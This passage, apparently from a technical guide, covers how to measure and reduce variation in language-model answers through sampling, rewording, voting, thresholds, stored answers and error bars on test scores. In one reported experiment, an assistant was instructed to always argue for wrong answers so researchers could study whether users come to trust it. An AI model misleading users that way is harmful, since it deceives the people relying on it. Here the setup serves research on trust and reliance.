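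This is a good reason to vary the wording as well as the sampling. Farquhar and colleagues suggested rephrasing as an extension of semantic entropy. With about the same compute, a tester could draw two answers to each of five checked wordings instead of ten answers to one, and calculate the entropy of all ten. If the answers agree within each wording but differ between wordings, the phrasing is the likely cause. The answers about Anne Redpath, which gave a different city for each wording, show this pattern. Rewording would still miss an error like "Microsoft" for Yahoo! Messenger, which came up under every wording. It also adds false alarms if some rewordings change the question.

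In a multiple-choice test, the order of the options needs to vary too. Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions and compared the winning answers by content. The winning answer stayed the same in every order for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement on a letter therefore reflects a preference for its position.

Another approach, described in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), steers a model towards answers with different meanings during sampling. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on free-text questions.

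### Choosing the number of samples and the temperature

Ten answers are a reasonable starting point. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for each short question, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit of voting from five or ten. But samples this small give only a rough estimate of the vote share. If eight of ten answers agree, the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, so a rule that treats 70% and 80% differently would mostly be separating questions by chance.

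Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the difference is more noticeable for a reasoning model, which works through the problem again each time. A much smaller model can group the ten answers by meaning, which takes at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Stopping early saves more computation. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus, and it needed an average of 19.8 answers instead of 50, with no increase in errors. A tester could start with three answers and continue to ten only if they disagree, though this would miss more of the rare alternatives.

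The temperature has to be high enough for alternatives to appear. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the test would wrongly indicate confidence. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, which balanced variety against accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

The tester should keep the temperature constant, because the scores depend on it. In the earlier example of a model whose answers are split between Edinburgh, London and Southampton, the entropy is 1.03 at a temperature of 1 and 0.85 at 0.5, although the model's knowledge is the same. If a model doesn't let the tester set the temperature, the tester can use the default and choose a threshold to suit it.

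### Setting a threshold

A threshold from a published test is unlikely to suit another model or another set of questions. To set a suitable one, a tester needs a few hundred questions with known answers, as similar as possible to those users will ask. The table shows invented results for 200 such questions, with ten answers to each.

| Keep the most common answer if | Questions kept | Correct, among those | Accuracy | Correct answers lost |
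|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 |
| At least 6 of 10 agree | 165 | 128 | 78% | 12 |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 130 | 110 | 85% | 30 |
| All 10 agree | 90 | 81 | 90% | 59 |

The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an unanswered question. For a quiz app, six matching answers out of ten may be enough. For a service that gives advice on benefits, an employee could check every question on which the ten answers don't all agree, which here means 110 of the 200.

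No threshold in this example reaches 95%, because nine of the errors are unanimous. The 90% is also imprecise, since 81 correct answers out of 90 are compatible with a true accuracy of 82% to 95%. A threshold tends to perform better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, so the tester should confirm the result on a separate set. The tester also has to repeat the procedure after changing models, because more of the new model's errors may be unanimous.

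The table also shows that the method isn't worth using if a model's answers are too often wrong even when they all agree, as with GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

### What to add when agreement isn't enough

A second model can catch some unanimous errors, provided it makes different mistakes. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B unanimously made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B got unanimously wrong. This is why adding a second model's internal activity improved the classifier. The classifier requires access to that activity, but anyone can ask two products the same question and compare the answers.

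Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

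These figures are consistent with the 9.6%, which covers every unanimous error by the first model, including those where the second model was right or undecided. Ding's figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, and four options leave only three possible wrong answers. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly on multiple-choice questions and common misconceptions.

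Passing doubtful questions to another model helps only if that model answers them better. Jourlin sent the 45% of questions with the least agreement between answers from one small open model to another, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 46% to 55%. In Ding's simulation, passing doubtful questions to more expensive GPT-4.1 models reached at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40%.

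A reliable source is the better check when an error would have serious consequences, because it doesn't depend on what any model has learned. Using one means finding the document that supports the answer and reading the relevant passage. A chatbot that searches the web may provide a link, but ten matching answers based on the same web page are only one piece of evidence. If the page is wrong, all ten will probably be wrong too, so a person checking them should look for a source that didn't take its information from that page.

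## Steadying answers and deciding when to rely on them

A developer can also try to make the answers steadier, but steadier answers are not always more accurate. For example, batch-invariant software and a temperature of zero make a model repeat its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### Majority voting

Taking the most common of several answers removes some of the variation that comes from chance. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a model has a probability *p* of being right each time, and it answers five times independently. The most common answer is right if at least three of the five are right, and the probability of that is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

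| | Question answered correctly 70% of the time | Question answered correctly 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 32% |
| Two users get the same answer, without voting | 58% | 52% |
| Two users get the same answer, with voting | 73% | 57% |

Voting makes the answers to both questions steadier but makes those to the second less accurate. On a test with only these two kinds of question, voting would raise the overall score if more than about 38% of the questions were of the 70% kind.

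When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice in five attempts, which happens 66% of the time. Voting therefore works best on questions where the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

Faghih and colleagues found both effects when the votes came from different wordings. On school mathematics problems, which the models mostly answered correctly, the majority result was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On the obscure questions in SimpleQA, it was slightly less accurate for 11 of the 13 models, but one percentage point more accurate for GPT-4.1, the best of the 13. The researchers took the majority of the labels, so different wrong answers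 counted together. A vote between the answers themselves might have been more accurate.

Taking a vote among five answers uses about five times as much computation as generating one. Voting on repeats of one wording also doesn't stop the answer from changing when the question is reworded. The developer has to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a vote, because leaving it out would let two guesses outvote three refusals.

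### Training on paraphrases

A developer who can train the model may be able to make it less sensitive to wording. Choi fine-tuned three small models on RoParQ questions, each paired with a paraphrase. Choi instructed the models to restate the question, write their own paraphrase and check that they would choose the same option again. The table gives the results before and after training, with the XParaCon scores again converted to deviations in percentage points (lower is steadier).

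| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

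All three models became steadier and more accurate on general knowledge. On mathematics, Llama became steadier but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less steady, so a developer has to measure both steadiness and accuracy.

The large improvement in Llama's consistency is partly due to how Choi chose the questions. Llama had answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would make it look steadier on them. Mistral and Qwen provide a fairer test, and their gains on general knowledge were small.

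To find more useful training examples, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Hallucination-R1*) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. A paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, found that the meaning had changed. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on these paraphrases and tested it on up to eight rewordings of each question. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions; PopQA is a separate set of factual questions.

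| Questions | Who wrote the test rewordings | Average accuracy | Every-time rate | At-least-once rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

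The every-time rate rose much more than average accuracy, and the at-least-once rate fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made Qwen steadier on questions it could already answer, rather than teaching it new facts. The fall in the at-least-once rate may mean fewer lucky guesses, but training could also have made some facts harder to recall. The gains also appeared with paraphrases written by other models, so Qwen had not merely adapted to one model's phrasing.

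Yu and colleagues call this training study preliminary. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering short factual questions. Training a third model on the same questions in their original wording would separate the effect of this practice from the effect of training on reworded questions. Even after training, the model failed on at least one wording of more than 80% of the questions.

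The method requires access to the model's weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service, and the developer has to repeat the training after moving to a new model.

### Self-paraphrasing

A model can also reword a question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues tested a single prompt that tells the model to write several paraphrases, use them to work out what the user means and give one answer. This requires no training, but it makes each reply longer. The table shows results on part of SimpleQA before and after applying this method. The last column is calculated from the others.

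| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
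| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues report that the method improved performance for six of the seven models, judging by their number of correct answers. But for five of those six, wrong answers increased far more than correct ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. Most models declined to answer much less often than before, even though the prompt told them to say if they didn't know.

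GPT-4.1 is the exception among the six, with a gain of 2.4 percentage points in correct answers and almost no added error. That gain is small enough to need a repeat test. GPT-4o arguably improved the most, although it was the only model whose correct answers fell. They fell by 2.5 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by 6.6. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-4o's score would rise by 4.1 points per 100 questions and GPT-4.1's by 2.2, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's would fall by 25.6.

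These results do not show whether the answers became steadier, because the researchers did not compare the new answers across different wordings. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, did so with a related method. They gave older models five equivalent questions alongside the one to answer, then tested five other wordings of each question. For Mixtral 8x7B, the results on 5,518 sets were:

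| Correct answers out of five | Without the extra questions | With the extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,029 | 4,196 |
| One to four | 868 | 263 |
| All five | 621 | 1,059 |

The answers became much steadier and, on the whole, more accurate. But the number of sets with no correct answer also rose for Mixtral and two of the other three models, so the method can make a model consistently wrong on questions it sometimes answered correctly before. The test probably exaggerates the gain in steadiness, because all five wordings came with the same extra questions, which made the prompts mostly identical. In a real product, different wordings might produce different extra questions.

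Accuracy did not rise for every model. Smaug-72B improved from 13.9% to 18.4% on this test but fell from 83.6% to 72.3% on another. In a separate comparison, Mixtral scored 73.5% without help, 78.0% when it wrote the equivalent questions in a separate step, and 75.3% when it wrote them and answered in one reply. That comparison used only 500 questions, so the 1.8-point gain from the single-reply method could easily be due to chance.

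### Fixed sources and stored answers

A developer can have the model look facts up in a fixed source, such as a dated copy of an official handbook, instead of answering from memory. This removes variation caused by changing web pages, but different wordings can still retrieve different passages, as they sometimes did in Atlas. Accuracy rises only if the source contains the right answer and the software finds it. Somebody also has to update the copy when the facts change.

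A stricter method is to store approved answers. A staff member checks an answer once, and the software returns the same text whenever someone asks an equivalent question. This is cheap to run and gives every user the same answer if the software matches the questions correctly.

Matching a new question to a stored one can produce many wrong answers. Lauriola and colleagues searched a database of 38 million questions and answers. Checks had put the accuracy of the stored answers at 93% for one part of the database and 96% for the rest. But the answer attached to the stored question that the search tool ranked most similar was correct for only 56.9% of 2,000 test questions. Their examples suggest that the tool confused related questions. It matched "How do you calculate dimensions?" with a question about the volume of a shape, and a question about whether expired yogurt is dangerous with one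 about how long it stays safe.

A few hundred approved answers to common questions are easier to manage than millions. The developer should test the matching with similar questions that need different answers, such as "Where is Anne Redpath buried?" when the stored question asks where she died. If no stored question matches closely enough, the software should use another method rather than return the nearest answer. Each stored answer also needs a source, a review date and someone responsible for keeping it current.

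### How much weight to give one answer

Some people would give little weight to any single answer if the model might have answered differently. Results from Yu and colleagues offer some support for this, even for a fairly strong model. The researchers took questions from SimpleQuestions that GPT-5 had answered correctly and reworded them with their larger paraphrasing model. GPT-5 then got 9.9% of the questions wrong when given one rewording of each, and 26.0% wrong on at least one of five rewordings. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary rewordings, because the researchers trained the paraphrasing model to cause errors.

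The chance that a chatbot would give a different answer matters only in proportion to its size. Suppose a chatbot always answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and answers the other 20 correctly half the time, with two possible answers to each. A user who asks a question once has a 90% chance of getting the right answer, which is good reason to give the answer considerable weight, even though some answers could have been different. If the user asks the same question again and gets a different answer, it must be one of the 20, and the chance that either answer is right falls to 50%. If the two answers match, the chance that they are right rises to about 94%.

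This calculation also supports the view that variation can be useful, because users could not see a chatbot's uncertainty if it always gave the same answer to each of the 20 difficult questions. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, argue that products should sometimes show people conflicting answers for this reason. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

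Disagreement between passages made people less likely to follow the AI, but most still did. When the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of the 57 people (95%) who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's, including 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer and saw only wrong passages. When three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 people (70%) switched to the majority answer, including 11 of the 16 who had started with the right answer and saw two wrong passages and one right one.

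After adjusting for other factors, Lee and colleagues found that conflicting passages improved people's scores on questions about the text when they read two passages, but found no significant effect when they read three. Some people who read three chose the majority answer. The experiment used only one main question, so we can't tell from it how large these effects would be on other topics.

Other studies suggest that people notice contradictions but don't always interpret them correctly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The contradictions also appeared within a single reply,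 where they are easier to notice than between replies on different days.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them students, a single answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, though a sample this small could miss one. Some participants took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy, and one thought that differing answers showed how knowledgeable the model was. How people think of chatbots may also matter. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, found that people who watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent replies.

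A different objection is that people and search engines also give varying answers, so only the error rate matters. This is a strong argument for someone who asks each question once. If two products are each right 90% of the time on that person's questions, the chance of an error is the same whether the mistakes are fixed or vary from run to run.

But it matters to the company running the product whether the errors fall on the same questions each time. If a chatbot always gets the same 10 questions out of 100 wrong, one test can find them and the company can store correct answers. If it has a 10% chance of error on every question, one test will find about ten errors, but the next will mostly find different ones. The average error rate can also hide differences between users. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, cultural background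 and command of the language, so sensitivity to wording may give some groups worse answers than others.

Replies can also conflict when each one is good on its own. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 security and privacy questions, ten times each. Qwen 3 was the least consistent, answering 89.6% of the questions consistently, and Llama 4 was the most, at 97.4%. The standard was lenient, requiring only that replies support each other more often than not. In one case, two highly rated replies from Gemini 3.1 agreed on the default file permissions in Linux, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. This difference would not show up in an error rate, but it could affect what a user does.

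The comparison between chatbots and human advisers also assumes that people treat the two alike. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser and then decided whether to change their answers. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. If that holds elsewhere, a chatbot will mislead more people than a human adviser with the same error rate.

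People also struggled to learn how reliable an assistant was. Some talked to an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others to one instructed to always argue for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue for wrong answers, but the result still suggests that users can't be relied on to discover a product's error rate on their own.

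A product's error rate is therefore the best starting point for deciding how much to trust it, and disagreement among its answers to the same question is a reason to trust any one of them less. Showing users several conflicting answers does not reliably convey this doubt. A product can instead compare the answers internally and tell users plainly when an answer is uncertain.

### A procedure for deployment

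1. **State the costs.** Estimate the cost of a wrong answer, a changed answer, a check by staff and a refusal. Suppose a wrong answer about benefits costs £50, a changed answer leads to a £5 phone call, and a check costs £4. For a user who has asked before, a question with two possible answers that the chatbot gets right 90% of the time has an expected cost of £5.90 (10% of £50, plus an 18% chance of a changed answer at £5). It is cheaper to have staff check it. At 95%, the expected cost is £2.98, so the chatbot should answer directly. If no staff are available and a refusal costs £5, it should decline the first question.

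2. **Set a required every-time rate.** Specify the number of wordings as well, for example "95% of questions answered correctly on all five wordings". A small test can't establish this. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the deployer needs a random sample of 59 questions with no failures, or 93 with only one. Questions with more serious consequences may need a higher rate and a separate test.

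3. **Test on real users' wordings.** Take questions from search logs, emails or earlier chats, with users' permission where necessary, and remove personal details. Group the ones that ask for the same thing and have a person check each group. Keep the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing, and include people who are writing in a second language. Also include requests that ask for several facts at once.

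4. **Compare remedies on the same questions.** Record correct, wrong and declined answers separately, along with the every-time rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results with self-paraphrasing show why a rise in correct answers isn't enough. Keep some questions aside for a final test, so that the chosen method doesn't look better than it is.

5. **Choose what to do with each kind of question.** The test results suggest where to start:

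| Result in the test | What to do |
|---|---|
| Correct on every wording | Answer directly |
| Usually correct, with scattered errors | Take a vote, and check when the votes are split |
| Wrong in the same way on most wordings | Use a fixed source or a stored answer, because voting won't help |
| Rarely correct, and no good source available | Decline, or pass the question to a person |

A link to a source does not count as a check, because many users won't open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when the reply had no explanation, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. If an error would be serious, staff should check the source before the user sees the answer.

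### What a user can do with two or three rewordings

Someone without a test set can ask the same question in two or three ways, each in a new chat. The wordings should ask for exactly the same thing without suggesting an answer, as in "Where did Anne Redpath die?" and "What was Anne Redpath's place of death?" If the answers conflict, the user should look for a reliable source rather than accept the majority answer.

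Matching answers are only mildly reassuring. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, whatever the wording, three attempts will all produce it 51% of the time. Three attempts will also often miss rarer answers. An answer that comes up 10% of the time won't appear in any of the three 73% of the time.

Repeated answers can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some participants said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they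 had checked a source.

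## Reporting variation between runs

An error bar on a test score shows how far the total might have differed by chance. Many answers can change from run to run while the total barely moves, so the error bar doesn't measure how stable the answers are.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in a test correctly. The score might have been different with other questions of the same kind, since some are harder than others, or if the model had answered the same questions again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions and combines the two effects in one formula:

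SE = √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on all possible questions. The number of questions is *n*, and the number of runs is *K*. *B* is the variance between questions, which measures how much the model's chance of answering correctly differs from one question to another. *W* is the average variance within a question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the variance for that question is *p*(1 − *p*).

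For example, a test with 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 60% and a *W* of 0.08 has a *B* of 0.16, because *B* and *W* add up to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, when answers are marked right or wrong. The standard error is √(0.24/1,000), or 1.55 percentage points, for one run and √(0.176/1,000), or 1.33 points, for five. Even with unlimited runs it would be 1.26 points, because repeats reduce only the part that comes from *W*. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 57.0% to 63.0% after one run and 57.4% to 62.6% after five.

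If the tester keeps the same 1,000 questions, the score varies less than this, because *B* no longer matters. Its standard deviation between runs is √(0.08/1,000), or about 0.9 points. But the chance that the model answers a question correctly in only one of two runs is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages twice *W*, or 16%. About 160 questions would therefore change between right and wrong from one run to the next, while the total would typically move by about one point.

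The same relationship lets a tester estimate *W* by running the test twice and halving the share of questions whose marks differ between the runs.

### Steady totals and unsteady answers

The three invented models below all score 60% on average on 1,000 questions. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Model | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs | Questions that change between two runs | Every-time rate, five runs | At-least-once rate, five runs |
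|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 600 questions, always wrong on 400 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Always right on 440, always wrong on 240, right half the time on 320 | 1.55 | 1.33 | 16% | 45% | 75% |
| Has a 60% chance of being right on every question | 1.55 | 0.69 | 48% | 8% | 99% |

The one-run error bar is the same for all three models, although their answers differ greatly in stability. After five runs, the least stable model has the smallest error bar, because averaging reduces the kind of variation it has. The error bars are correct, but a user who wants to know whether tomorrow's answer will match today's needs the last three columns.

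*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. One set asked about simple tables of data and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Despite the similar averages, the models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than those about arguments.

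Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, found that total scores varied very little between runs. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 a set of 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects, and ran each model five times with each of three prompts. The standard deviation of the total scores was between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and the best and worst runs never differed by more than 1.6 points.

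The least steady combination was GPT-5 mini with a prompt that told it to base its answers on the official Scrum guide. It averaged 92.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.583 points. If the results on different questions vary independently, this implies a *W* of about 0.034, so about 7% of the questions, or 67, would change between right and wrong from one run to the next. This estimate is rough because a standard deviation calculated from five totals is imprecise. Marks for each question in each run would give the number directly.

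Totals can also vary far more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Much of this variation is due to the small number of tasks. But even if every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, independent results would produce a standard deviation of only 4.7 points. Something may therefore have affected many tasks at once in some runs, although 23 runs are too few to rule out chance. One possible cause is the marking, because a model wrote new marking criteria for each run and then applied them.

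### Mistakes that make error bars misleading

When a test includes several answers to each question, the standard error should be calculated from the average mark for each question. Treating five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent results makes the standard error too small. In the main example, it gives 0.69 points instead of the correct 1.33. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every rerun gives identical results. The reruns then add no information, but a tester who treated them as independent could make a small difference between two models look as statistically significant as they liked by adding more reruns.

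The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST's February announcement summarises, separates "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which also covers similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(*W*/(*nK*)), or 0.40 points after five runs in the example. This measure suits a company whose test contains every question its product has to answer. Most tests sample from a much wider range of possible questions, so the larger figure of 1.33 points is usually right.

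Groups of related questions need another correction. A model tends to get several questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions in a group, *s̄* is the average score on the whole test, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

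A paraphrase set is also a group of related questions. If all the sets are the same size, the tester can average the marks within each set and treat each average as one result. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each in five wordings, and that the model's accuracy is 60% and the average variance within a set is 0.08. The standard error is then 3.0 percentage points. Treating the wordings as 1,000 separate questions would understate it as 1.55 points.

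These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this, and that the resulting error bars are usually far too narrow. If a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the formulas give a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. An exact binomial interval runs from 88% to 100%.

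Lowering the temperature can remove variation between runs without making the score more precise. Miller considers a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions (*B*) is 1/12 and the variance between runs on the same question (*W*) is 1/6, so repeated runs can remove up to two thirds of the total. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so *W* is zero and *B* rises to 1/4. The error after one run is the same at both temperatures, but repeating the test at zero doesn't reduce it. Testing at zero also hides variation that customers would see at the default setting.

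The choice of judge can add an error that more questions will not reduce, because the same judge marks them all. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed how three judges marked 141 replies from a safety test. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. Messing also tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, and found that rewording the instructions but not the questions accounted for only 2.7% of the variance.

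### More runs or more questions?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs make a score more precise. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little variation for repeats to remove. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. In the 1,000-question example, the limit on this narrowing is 18%.

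They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to measure *B* and *W*, then spending most of the remaining budget on more questions. But if questions are expensive to write and check, the money may be better spent on extra runs. Their formula for the most efficient number of runs is √((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer)). In the example, *W*/*B* is 0.5, so if each checked question costs £5 and each marked answer costs 10p, the best number of runs is five.

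Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question cancels out much of the difference in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most tests, changes in the models' answers between runs contributed more to the remaining uncertainty than the choice of questions.

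Wang gives typical figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per model and no matching of questions, one model has to lead by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Matching the questions or averaging over many runs reduces the required lead to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because the 14% and 23% apply to a single model's score. Small tests remain a problem even with matched questions. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the next one in their ranking, and 12 of the 15 differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Miller estimates, using invented but plausible variances, that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

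All this advice is about making totals more precise. Measuring how often the answers change requires at least two runs, even if repeats barely make the total more precise.

### What test reports include now

In 2024, Miller observed that most reports of question-and-answer tests highlighted the highest score and gave no error bars. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models did give them, but Miller considered those for reading tests too narrow because they ignored groups of related questions. In a 2026 survey of ten benchmarks, Messing found that two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, gave error bars for the variation due to the choice of questions. None of the ten separated out the variation due to prompts or temperature.

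Independent testers often run small tests more times than large ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that in the fall of 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 30 questions of AIME25, a mathematics test, ten times, but ran the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. This is a sensible way to make total scores more precise. With the variances from the 1,000-question example, ten runs would reduce the standard error on 30 questions from 8.9 to 7.5 points, while one run of 12,000 questions would already have a standard error of about 0.4. But one run of MMLU-Pro can't show how many answers would change in a second run. The same paper reports that OpenAI's test software for its gpt-oss models also repeats tests by default.

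*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's advice on matched questions and related groups, and also runs every configuration three times. Mikaelson and colleagues report variation across identical prompts separately from variation across changed prompts, and factual tests could do the same. *Humanity's First Exam* includes a score for being right repeatedly, though mostly on tasks other than recalling facts.

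### What official bodies ask for

NIST has two relevant publications, neither of which is binding. In AI 800-3, which deals with statistics, Keller and colleagues demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model in addition to the two kinds of accuracy. This method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and they applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often produces narrower intervals than simple averages and can separate variation between questions from variation within them. It requires more assumptions about the data but provides ways to check some of them.

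NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers benchmarking from setting objectives to reporting results. It notes that scores vary with the choice of questions and the model's sampling, and suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. It treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

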